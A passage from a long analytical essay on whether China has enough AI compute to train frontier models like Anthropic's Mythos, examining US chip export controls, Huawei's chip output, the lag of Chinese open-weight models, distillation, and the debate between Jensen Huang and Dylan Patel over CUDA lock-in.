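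In April, Mowshowitz asked where all the Huawei data centres abroad were if China had chips to spare. Shilov reports that in September Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because it couldn't meet demand at home, which would explain the lack of data centres abroad. Huawei therefore does not have "plenty" of chips in any ordinary sense.

Chinese output is growing, though. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, describes a reported plan by DeepSeek to install 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at one site in Inner Mongolia. China's industry ministry set the 9,800 exaFLOPS target in Hart's title, and one exaFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second. If the ministry is counting 16-bit operations, its target equals the computing power of about 10 million H100s. That would be a huge increase, but only half the computing power that American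 companies had sold by the end of 2025.

### How much compute did Mythos need?

The number of chips a training run needs is its total FLOP divided by the FLOP one chip can do in the time available. Suppose a lab wants to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. It uses 910Cs, which have a peak of 8 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and keeps them busy 40% of the time.

10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 40,000 chips

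China clearly has enough chips for a run of this size. Even if slow memory, waiting and breakdowns cut utilization from 40% to 25%, the run would need about 64,000 chips, or about a quarter of a year's output on Wing VC's low estimate. China's 5% of world compute is very roughly a million H100-equivalents, and the same run at 40% utilization would take about 32,500 H100s.

In April nobody outside Anthropic knew whether 10^26 was close to the right number. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, gave the first good indication in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan (2026) wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's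 Shortform*, a LessWrong thread about the article, an Anthropic employee has confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, a large later part of training in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks.

But "most" may not include Mythos. In a reply in that thread, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic could have used more computing power for Mythos and Claude Fable, which he groups together, without contradicting the statement. Mythos might not count as a released model, since Anthropic withheld it from the public in April. Nesov assumes 3 × 10^26 operations for the first version of Fable. This is an outsider's guess, but it is useful for testing Huang's claim. At 40% utilisation, a run of that size needs about 120,000 910Cs for 90 days, or 40,000 for nine months. The 90-day run would use nearly half of Huawei's 2026 output on the low estimate, but would still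 fit inside the data centre that DeepSeek reportedly plans.

Huang was therefore closer to the truth about the amount of compute than his critics allowed. Wildeford called his claim "just plainly false", largely because China has no Blackwells or similarly capable chips. Without them, a training run is slower and more expensive but still possible. Huang's claim that China also has the same type of compute was weaker. China makes neither Amazon's Trainium chips, which Wildeford says Anthropic used to train Mythos, nor Google's TPUs, which are the guess of a commenter under *My picture of the present in AI*, another LessWrong post.

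China's chips also belong to many companies, so the country could have enough in total without any one lab having enough. Mowshowitz thinks China could pool them in theory but won't. Two labs could also each use 10^26 FLOP and get models of different ability. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress for most of the recent growth in what models can do, and a lab without Anthropic's methods would need more compute to reach the same level. Huang partly acknowledged this when he said "an extraordinary company" had trained Mythos.

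Methods spread and improve, though, which helps Huang's case over time. Nesov thinks techniques that became available in 2026 make compute about three times as effective. If so, a lab with them could train a model like the first Fable with 10^26 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^26. This is why Kaplan's statement alarmed backslashN. Many proposed international agreements on AI assume that governments can monitor every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model, and that becomes harder as the necessary cluster shrinks. Huang had said in April that China was already past the threshold Patel was worried about, and he may well have been right about the compute needed for one training run.

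### Research and inference need far more

The final training run accounts for only a small part of a leading lab's compute. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at almost $10 billion. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost about $210 million at an illustrative rental price of $3 an hour, or 2% of that quarter's spending. Even if Mythos took three times as much compute, its run would cost only about 6%. Most of the rest goes to experiments and running finished models for customers.

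Experiments need compute because researchers can't tell which of their ideas work until they have tried them. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, in the same article that shows how little of it many Claude models needed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple equation, taken from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, to show how researchers and compute combine:

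software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

The equation can be used to test Huang's claim that China's "army" of AI researchers is its fundamental advantage. If Chinese labs had as much research talent as American ones but a tenth of the compute for experiments, their software would improve at about a third of the American speed (0.1^0.45 ≈ 0.35). To keep pace, they would need six to seven times as many researchers as the American labs, and Huang says China has half of the world's AI researchers. The exponents are only one modeller's assumption, and Chinese labs can also copy ideas that others have already tested. But if the equation is even roughly right, better algorithms can't fully substitute for compute, because labs need compute to find them.

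Running a model as powerful as Mythos at scale also takes a lot of hardware. A model performs about two operations per token for each parameter it is using. The commenter who guessed at TPUs also guessed that Mythos uses perhaps 800 billion parameters at a time, which would mean 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP per token. A copy that produces 50 tokens a second would then need 8 × 10^13 FLOP per second. If slow memory limits a 910C to 20% of its peak, one chip can run two copies. The 40,000 chips from the training example could run 80,000 copies, and the million copies that Patel worried about would need 500,000 chips. This single use of one model would therefore take around two years of Huawei's output on the low estimate.

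China's AI companies also have to serve customers, and a chip can't be used for research while it is answering their questions. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Dylan Patel and Patrick Schaabi, 2026), an article from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the monthly users of ByteDance's chatbot Doubao at 345 million. American labs have the same problem, but with much more hardware. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used between 20% and 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. That is roughly four to six times as much as all Chinese companies owned. *AI scaling* also warns that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

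Patel said that any additional compute helps. Huang kept returning to whether China already had enough, which was the part of the argument he could win.

### Why does anyone pay Nvidia's premium?

Smith questions Huang's claim that China already has enough computing power. Nvidia makes up to $120 billion a year in profit, most of it from AI chips. Smith asks why companies pay so much more for Nvidia's chips if they could do just as well by wiring together cheap older ones, and why China would want to buy from Nvidia if it already has all the compute it needs.

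Huang answered the first question by saying that American companies are short of electricity, so they value chips that get the most out of each watt. In China, he said, energy is abundant enough to be effectively free, so "what do you care about performance per watt for?" This makes sense as far as it goes. An American company that can't buy more electricity will pay heavily for a chip that does more with each megawatt, while a Chinese company with power to spare can put up with a less efficient one. The high price of Nvidia's chips in America therefore doesn't prove that Chinese companies couldn't manage without them.

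Smith's argument also doesn't refute Huang's main claim, which was that Chinese chips were good enough to train Mythos, not that they were as good as Nvidia's. A premium shows that buyers find Nvidia's chips cheaper or faster to use overall, but Chinese chips could still do the job.

Smith's second question is much harder for Huang. In March, Huang had announced purchase orders from China for the H200. Those customers already had cheap electricity, so they must have wanted the chips for some other reason. Huang said Nvidia's chips are easier to program and have a better ecosystem. Both are real advantages, but a chip that is easier to program also usually provides more usable compute, because it spends less time idle. Smith also noticed that Huang described China's researchers as "limited in compute" while praising their clever algorithms. China's own developers say the same about their compute,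 which is hard to reconcile with the claim that China has plenty of it.

Cheap electricity can do little about a shortage of chips, as a rough calculation shows. Matching one B200 takes about three 910Cs, which would draw 4.5 kilowatts by the earlier allowance. If Nvidia's chip is 2.5 times as efficient, it draws 1.8 kilowatts. Over four years, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity for the 910Cs would cost about $7,600. Free electricity would save a Chinese company that money, but the company would still need about three chips instead of one, from a supplier that can't fill its orders.

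Huang was right that China has plenty of electricity. Yew and Wen describe its huge build-out of generation in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (2026). His claim that it has data centres "sitting completely empty, fully powered" is more doubtful. Everlyn and colleagues mapped more than 1,000 Chinese facilities and call the idea that "China is empty" a lazy assumption, though they acknowledge repeated reports of high vacancy rates. They put total data-centre capacity, including centres not built for AI, at over 24 gigawatts in China and 56 gigawatts in the United States. China therefore has more than 40% as much data-centre capacity as the United States but, on Epoch's figures, at most about 7% as much AI compute, which suggests that it is short of good chips rather than data centres.

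Several of Huang's critics seized on this. Mowshowitz asked why the data centres would be empty if China had all the chips it needed, and Wildeford wrote, "Imagine if China had the chips!" Their argument doesn't depend on whether the buildings are empty. Where chips rather than power are the bottleneck, a company can put each new chip to work almost at once, without having to store it until someone can connect it. Huang brought up China's energy to show that China could do without Nvidia, but the same energy means that any H200s Nvidia delivers would add to China's compute quickly.

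## Are the controls holding back Chinese AI?

Smith subtitled his article on the debate "Export controls are holding back Chinese AI." He is probably right. There is strong evidence that the controls leave Chinese labs short of compute, but much weaker evidence of how many months the shortage delays them.

### Smith's case

Smith had set out his evidence more fully on 2 January in *America's chip export controls are working*, which quoted estimates by the Institute for Progress, the think tank Stapp co-founded. The institute compared how much AI compute the United States and China would each gain from chips made in 2026. If China got no American chips, legally or by smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much as China. If Nvidia could sell China unlimited H200s, the American advantage would shrink to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The ranges are wide partly because Blackwell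 chips are much faster in 4-bit arithmetic than in 8-bit, and partly because nobody knows how many H200s Chinese companies would buy.

Both estimates describe extremes that never happened. Smugglers did bring chips into China, and Washington never allowed unlimited H200 sales. Feith (2026), a former Trump administration official who supports the controls, said in his Senate testimony, *AI and the American Dream*, that China had not received any H200s by April. In November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the chip.

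Smith then argues that limited compute is the main reason Chinese models are worse than American ones, and that they will catch up if China can buy H200s. This is harder to establish, because the best Chinese models are only months behind, while a country that gains a twentieth of the new compute might be expected to fall years behind. Either Chinese labs have more compute than estimated, or they are making up for the shortage in other ways, and there is evidence for both.

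### What Chinese developers say

Patel told Huang that leaders at DeepSeek and Qwen had called compute their bottleneck. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, a technical report from December 2025, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that their model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because they had trained it with fewer FLOP, and that they planned to use more next time. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led the development of Qwen, said that serving customers used up most of Alibaba's compute, while OpenAI could use a great deal of compute for next-generation research. Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years at no more than 20%.

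These statements show a shortage, but American labs are short of compute too. Chinese companies' statements from November 2026 are better evidence about the controls because they followed a specific rule change. Chinese labs had been renting American chips in other countries, and *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the Commerce Department's rule to stop this. Anyone supplying American chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if the data centre gives companies from China and other embargoed countries more compute than about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, roughly a fortieth of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

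The day before the rule took effect, Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, told investors that it "sets everyone back in China". Lau expected delays to the next versions of Tencent's models (ABC News, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, 2026). Inference and cloud revenue were unaffected for the time being, according to notes on the same call by the Chinese technology blog 卫夕指北 (*小微日活3000万*, 2026). Alibaba said its cloud growth would slow over the coming year and return to its previous pace in 2028 (EconoTimes, *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten*, 2026).

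Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, normally leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas compute, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). DeepSeek already seems to be rationing. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) describes reports from November that the company had capped daily use for non-paying users and cut off their long conversations to save compute.

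A lab can blame a chip shortage for a late model, and Beijing can use one to justify subsidising domestic chips, so these complaints are somewhat weaker evidence. But Lau was giving shareholders bad news, and DeepSeek's researchers were explaining a weakness in their own model, so neither had an obvious reason to invent the shortage.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

In May, *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026), a critical article by the Internet Governance Project, observed that the debate had moved from whether chip controls could contain China to how long they could delay it. Analysts usually estimate the American lead in capability by taking the best open-weight model and finding how long ago a closed American model was equally good. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this gives a rough measure of how far China is behind.

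In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind closed models as of 3 December 2026. Kimi scored 337 on an index that combines the results of many tests. The first publicly available closed model to score at least that much, Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

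The lag grows by a day every day until a stronger open-weight model comes out, and then it drops. It was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew to 93 over the next 29 days because no better open-weight model appeared. A lab that releases its models a month late will look a month further behind, even if its researchers are just as good.

Other analysts measure the lag differently. Epoch AI averages it over time on its own capabilities index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the research group METR on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would need. Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a lag of 4.4 months means closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis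 on LessWrong, compares models on 17 public and private benchmarks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* charts the lag of each open-weight model that beat all earlier ones.

| Analysis | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 2026 | About 2 to 3.5 months |
| Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
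| Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The LessWrong analysis found a much longer lag on private benchmarks than on public ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises a model's scores without making it more useful. Tests also go out of date as models master them, so SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* divides history into eras and judges early models by the benchmarks that mattered at the time.

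None of these figures exactly measures the gap between the United States and China. They leave out closed Chinese models and models that American labs have built but not released. Anthropic was withholding Mythos when Huang and Patel spoke, so a comparison of public models that week would have understated the American lead. Three to four months is a reasonable estimate for the public models of late 2026, but the private benchmarks suggest it may be too low.

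### Why the lag doesn't measure the effect of the controls

The effect of the controls is the difference between Chinese labs' actual lag and the lag they would have had without the controls, but nobody can observe the lag without controls. Suppose the actual lag is three months. If Chinese labs would be one month behind with free access to Nvidia's chips, the controls have set them back two months. If they would be two months ahead, the controls have set them back five months. The actual lag alone therefore can't show how large the effect is.

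The lag also depends on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. This shortens the lag by letting a lab learn from a rival's expensive training without paying for it, and it can hide the effect of the controls. When American labs block distillation, the lag can grow even if the chip rules stay the same. Z.ai, another Chinese lab, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, The Business Times reports. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot has responded to similar barriers at OpenAI and Anthropic by distilling Google and Meta models instead.

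The lag also depends on talent and algorithms. If a researcher at a Chinese lab finds a way to train the same model with half the compute, the lag may shrink even though the controls deny the lab just as many chips as before.

Chinese companies have also gotten around the controls. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, about 660,000, would be a third of China's compute. Renting chips overseas added more, and Cornelißen cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to the development of Kimi K3. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it came out, but because it was reportedly developed with Nvidia chips, that figure is little evidence of what a Chinese lab could do without them. The smuggling and rental weaken the case that the existing controls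 worked well, but they also weaken Huang's claim that China can manage without Nvidia.

The rule on overseas data centres should be a better test, because analysts can compare Chinese releases before and after it. If Moonshot and Tencent slow down, that will be good evidence that access to American chips matters. The comparison will still be imperfect, because American labs tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time. So far the evidence is mainly the companies' own forecasts, and the best open-weight model still dates from before the rule.

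The effect of the controls could also grow. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from Hamre's think tank, CSIS, argues that China had enough chips to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used around 100,000. But if training runs keep growing at the same rate, a leading model will need millions of chips by 2030, and a shortage that Chinese labs can work around now could become decisive. Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP is a reason to doubt that forecast, since training runs may not need to grow so fast if algorithms keep improving.

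### What the equipment controls do

The most important equipment control is the ban on EUV machines. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while the older machines in Chinese factories use light of 193 nanometres. A factory with older machines can still make very fine patterns, but it has to split each pattern into parts and print them in separate passes, which must line up almost perfectly. Every extra pass takes machine time and can spoil chips. If a process needed 30 extra steps and 99% of chips survived each one, only about 74% would survive them all.

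SMIC reached 7nm without EUV in 2022, and critics took this as a sign that the controls had failed. Smith calls it a "Potemkin breakthrough" because the process had poor yields and reported reliability problems. SMIC then delayed its 5nm process until at least 2026. Chinese engineers have also built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. It generates the right light, but at the time of Smith's post it had not produced a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The hardest parts to copy include the mirrors, which only the German company Zeiss can make well enough.

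The EUV ban also predates the October 2022 rules. Feith traces it to American coordination with the Netherlands from 2019 and calls it the clearest success of export controls. It is the best evidence for Smith's subtitle, because its effect is much easier to follow than the effect of chips on test scores. China can't buy the machine and nobody there can yet make a working substitute, so Chinese factories are stuck at older nodes.

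In April Smith added that the success of the equipment controls is "the only reason" anyone is debating the chip controls. His January post explains that American chips matter because Chinese factories can't make enough good AI chips. If they could, allowing or blocking Nvidia's sales would have little effect on China's compute.

"Only" is a little too strong, though. A Chinese company doesn't need a Chinese factory if it can send its designs to TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea, which both have EUV machines. Huawei did this through intermediaries, and Feith warns that American rules may still let some Chinese firms order advanced chips from foreign factories. The shortage therefore depends on blocking these orders as well as keeping EUV machines out of China.

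Schneider goes further in ChinaTalk and asks whether AI chip exports are "a red herring". He argues that Washington can influence both how many chips China buys and how many it makes, but has argued endlessly about the purchases and done almost nothing new to limit production. Without foreign tools, he writes, Chinese factories could not produce even the "meager amounts" they make today. In July 2025 the Trump administration promised controls on the components of chipmaking machines, but it had not introduced them by the time he wrote. It also shelved a rule covering the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies after Beijing retaliated with limits on rare earths. Feith adds that China still buys huge amounts of equipment from Japanese and Dutch suppliers, and from American firms that ship from outside the United States. Some members of Congress want to close these gaps with a bill called the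 MATCH Act.

Schneider is right that equipment deserves more attention than Huang and Patel gave it. A chipmaking machine can produce chips for years, but a factory needs time to install it and get good chips out of it. A lab can use a finished chip like the H200 almost at once. Based on the Institute for Progress figures, unlimited H200 sales could have erased most of the American advantage in new compute within a year, so chip sales do matter over the "few critical years" that Patel cared about.

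### Did scarcity make China stronger?

Huang instead credited the shortage with the clever algorithms for which he praised China's researchers. A lab that lacks the chips to improve a model by making it bigger has to find a method that needs less computing power, and it keeps that method even if chips become plentiful later. On this view, China's labs have learned to compete with fewer chips because of the controls.

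There is some evidence that Chinese AI has kept advancing despite the controls. DeepSeek built one of its best-known models on Nvidia's slowed-down H800. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the lag near ten months when DeepSeek V3 appeared in December 2024 and at about two to three and a half months in 2026, so the gap narrowed while the controls were in force. In November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, matches models with two to three trillion. Lau told investors that Tencent's computing efficiency was rising quickly every year, according to TMTPost's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026).

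But the controls backfire in this way only if scarcity produces larger gains than the lost chips would have. If the controls halve a lab's compute, the lab has to become twice as efficient as it would otherwise have been just to make up the loss. American labs have far more chips and still work hard on efficiency, as Kaplan's figures show, so much of the Chinese progress would probably have happened anyway. And on the call where Lau praised Tencent's efficiency, he also said the next model would probably take longer, so efficiency had evidently not made up for the lost chips.

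If Huang is right about the algorithms, the scarcity that may have made Chinese labs better also makes new chips more useful to them, which is awkward for his argument. A lab that has learned to do twice as much with each chip gets twice as much out of every H200 that Nvidia sells it.

The other version of the argument concerns hardware. When Chinese companies can't rely on American chips, they buy domestic ones, and the revenue pays for better designs and factories. CSIS's *Export Controls* says the controls led China to speed up its drive for self-sufficiency and opposes expanding them. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes Chinese firms switching to local suppliers in case new controls cut them off. It cites a projection by the research firm TrendForce that domestic companies will supply half of China's AI chip market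 in 2026. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* adds that poorly conceived export controls have often backfired.

The market share is limited evidence, because Chinese companies can gain share without making more chips. Suppose they sell one chip for every three that Nvidia sells, which gives them 25% of the market. If the controls then block two of Nvidia's three sales, the Chinese share rises to 50% even though Chinese sales haven't changed. Chinese output has grown, but the share alone doesn't show by how much, or whether the controls caused the growth.

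China's push for self-sufficiency is also older than the chip controls. CSIS notes that Chinese capacity for older types of chip grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025, a period that began eight years before the October 2022 rules. Feith points out that China also came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones, though the United States never imposed comparable controls on them. He thinks selling chips would not stop China from building its own industry and would help pay for it.

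Still, Beijing could have wanted self-sufficiency all along and pursued it harder because of the controls. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the latest restrictions to reduce China's access to chips in the short term and give Beijing more reason to develop its own. The chip controls give Huawei customers it might otherwise lose to Nvidia, but the equipment controls limit how many of them it can supply. Huawei can therefore have a record year and still be unable to meet demand at home.

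Smith also argues that China's government would welcome the controls if they really helped its chip industry, but it keeps asking Washington to end them. This is less convincing because Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20, which Washington was willing to sell. Feith thinks Chinese resistance may also be one reason no H200s had arrived by April. He suggests that some officials wanted to push labs towards Huawei, while others may have been holding out for Blackwells or already getting better chips by other routes. Beijing's behaviour is consistent with wanting American compute now and a Chinese replacement later, but it doesn't show which of the two the controls affect more.

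## Would selling chips keep China on American technology?

Huang's main argument for selling chips to China was that Chinese developers would then keep writing software for American hardware. He was right that moving software between chips takes a lot of work. But engineers had DeepSeek's latest major model running on Huawei, Nvidia and AMD chips within weeks of its release, and Beijing has kept out most of the Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to let China buy.

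### The case for lock-in

By Huang's count, half of the world's AI developers are in China, and every program they write for CUDA gives the next buyer a reason to choose Nvidia's chips. Developers also trust CUDA because so many people have tested it. Huang told Patel that when something fails, the fault is probably in the developer's own code, not in "the mountain of code underneath".

Huang compared CUDA to x86, which most PCs use, and Arm, which most phones use. These two main families of processor instructions have kept their markets for decades, in large part because a program built for one doesn't run directly on the other. That makes switching between them harder than switching car brands.

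The argument is strongest when it includes what happens after Chinese labs are forced off Nvidia. Switching chips takes a lot of work, which normally helps Nvidia keep its customers. But if the chip controls make Chinese labs switch, they will have rewritten their software, retrained their engineers and helped Huawei fix its bugs. The work of switching again would then discourage them from leaving Huawei. Chinese open models would also be tuned for Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips, by the time they reached other countries. A company in Nairobi or Jakarta with no chip programmers of its own would then have a reason to buy Huawei's hardware.

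Huang has not changed his mind. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the country is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology".

### Who gains besides Nvidia?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has made what Mowshowitz describes as a stronger form of Huang's argument. Sacks argues that if Nvidia's hardware and CUDA dominate in China, American models and applications will dominate there too, because they are all part of one tech stack. This would be a much bigger gain than chip sales. Huang says that applications are the most important layer of his "five-layer cake".

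So far the opposite has happened. DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia hardware, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, and both competed with American models. Nvidia's dominance in chips evidently didn't stop China from developing strong models of its own.

An Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre uses Chinese electricity and, as Mowshowitz points out, runs Chinese models for Chinese applications, so the chip is the only American layer of the cake. In ChinaTalk, Schneider went through the layers and concluded that only Nvidia and its American rival AMD gain commercially from selling AI chips to China.

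Which hardware a Chinese model runs on most efficiently makes some difference, though Mowshowitz thinks it makes none. A country that relies on American chips can lose access to them, which gives Washington leverage that it wouldn't have over Huawei's customers. Sales also help pay for Nvidia's research, though only a little at present. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the third quarter came to $2.4 billion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), which is less than 3% of the $89 billion in data-centre revenue that Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B amid AI spending* gives for the previous quarter.

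### How hard is it to change chips?

When Patel pointed out that Tesla and Apple hadn't locked China in, Huang replied that Nvidia is not a car company. That is fair, since drivers don't write software for their cars. But he didn't answer the point about the iPhone. Developers do write apps for the iPhone, and Chinese phone makers still took much of the market.

Patel also cited Anthropic, which runs its models on three kinds of chip. Huang said this takes a lot of work, and earlier in the interview he had called Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend". He explained that Google and Amazon invested in Anthropic early, when Nvidia didn't, and that Anthropic adapted its software to their chips. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had already done much of that work by the time Nvidia was ready to invest. Anthropic's history gives each man some support, because a leading lab can do without Nvidia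 but may then stay with whichever chips it adopted first.

Whether switching is worthwhile depends mostly on how much compute a company buys, because the cost of adapting the software is roughly fixed while the savings grow with every chip. If the work took 50 engineers who each cost $1 million a year, the annual total of $50 million would be about 0.1% of what Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure in a year, but far more than most university labs could afford. Patel made a similar distinction when he said that professors need CUDA, while the five cloud companies that provide 60% of Nvidia's revenue can write their own low-level code. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are much more like the cloud companies than the professors.

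Two studies from July measured the work of moving to Huawei. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes moving two inference jobs from CUDA to a machine with 16 Ascend 910 chips. Both jobs used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller version of DeepSeek's new model. Yu had to make twelve patches to Huawei's version of the serving software, and turned off several features that normally speed up inference because they caused errors. In one job, throughput peaked at about four streams of requests and fell when Yu added more. The chips crashed often enough that Yu had a separate program check the service every 30 seconds and restart it when necessary.

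Both jobs eventually ran correctly. Every new version of the software needs more patches and testing, which Yu calls a "portability tax". Yu used only one machine and chose demanding jobs, so a simpler model would probably have been easier to move. Still, Huawei officially supported the model Yu used.

The other study, *SLAI T-Rex* by the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's AI Training Platform Team (2026), gave the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro further training on Huawei 910Cs. With a publicly available recipe, the chips did useful work at only 11.67% of their peak speed. The team changed how the chips divided up the model and rewrote some of the low-level code, which raised the figure to 34.22%, as good as having nearly three times as many chips.

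The result shows how much a lab can lose when it first moves to Huawei and how much of that loss good engineers can recover. The team also used an AI agent to rewrite some of the code, which supports Mowshowitz's prediction that switching will get easier as AI does more of the work. Easier switching would help labs return to Nvidia as well as leave it.

### DeepSeek on Huawei

Huang told Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek came out on Huawei first. Nine days after the interview, DeepSeek released a preview of V4. eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026) describes the models as explicitly tuned for Chinese chips. DeepSeek had reportedly given Huawei several weeks with an early version and given American chipmakers no early access.

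Reports conflict on which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's. The Daily Star, citing Reuters, reported a narrower claim from Huawei, that its chips had done part of the training for the smaller Flash model. DeepSeek didn't say whether it had also used Nvidia chips, but an unnamed Trump administration official said DeepSeek had trained V4 on Nvidia's most advanced ones. Quartz (2026) concluded that nobody outside knew how the training was split. The evidence clearly supports only that Huawei chips did some of the training for Flash.

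Other Chinese labs also still relied on American chips for training. Moonshot reportedly developed Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips outside China. In July, *SLAI T-Rex* observed that most research on the later stages of training very large models, including work by DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, was still closely tied to CUDA or Google's TPUs.

Huawei made more progress with inference. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei's documentation described support for V4 from the day of release, while Nvidia's serving software didn't work well with the model. SemiAnalysis fixed part of it, and Nvidia's engineers adopted the fix. AMD's software also worked poorly for the first few days, but AMD's engineers made it much faster within a month.

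By September, even old American chips could run the model. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes the Flash model running on four AMD cards of a type launched in 2021. The cards produced about 89 tokens a second for one user and about 1,330 a second in total for 64 simultaneous users.

Huang was therefore right that a Chinese lab could favour Huawei and that this would put American chips at a disadvantage, but the worst problems were over within weeks. Patel had said he trusted Nvidia's engineers to adapt to a model tuned for another company's chips, and so far he has been right.

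DeepSeek also has good reasons to support both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. A lab that can't be sure of getting either would be foolish to depend on only one. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek, 2026) describes using TileLang, a specialised programming language, for low-level code. A language like this can have a separate translator for each make of chip, so a lab has less to rewrite when it switches.

### Would Chinese models take Huawei's chips abroad?

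Patel doubted that a model tuned for Huawei would persuade foreign buyers to choose Huawei's chips. By the time China was exporting them in quantity, he said, Nvidia would be at 1.6nm and Huawei might still be at 7nm. The tuning would have to make the model run better on Huawei's older chip than on Nvidia's far more advanced one.

Nvidia's B200 has a peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic about 2.8 times that of Huawei's 910C, so a model tuned for the 910C could lose roughly 64% of its efficiency in moving to the B200 and still run as fast per chip as it did on the 910C. Huawei could win some buyers with a smaller tuning advantage if it also offered a big discount.

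Huang answered that a better process node accounts for only a small part of the difference between chips. He said that transistors improved by about 75% between Hopper and Blackwell, but that Blackwell was 50 times as good, which implies that architecture and software contributed a factor of about 29. Mowshowitz takes the 50 to mean energy efficiency on a particular task, since the chips' raw speeds are much closer. Huang's general point is sound, because good software can make up for many of the limits of old hardware. But Nvidia achieved those gains, and it would be surprising if Huawei overtook it through architecture and software while also using worse transistors.

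Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide, and people in other countries can download Chinese models and run them on the Nvidia chips they already have. Wildeford calls lock-in Huang's strongest argument but thinks it works against him. In the reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Wildeford writes that the world already depends on CUDA and that selling chips to China doesn't increase that dependence. But Huang was predicting what would happen in "a few years time", so one year without Huawei exports doesn't prove him wrong.

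### What Beijing allows

Mowshowitz and Wildeford both argued in April that Beijing would never let Nvidia win the Chinese market. Mowshowitz wrote that China's government would stop Nvidia's sales if they ever threatened Huawei's business. On this view, selling chips would harm American security without creating the lasting dependence on American technology that was supposed to justify the sales.

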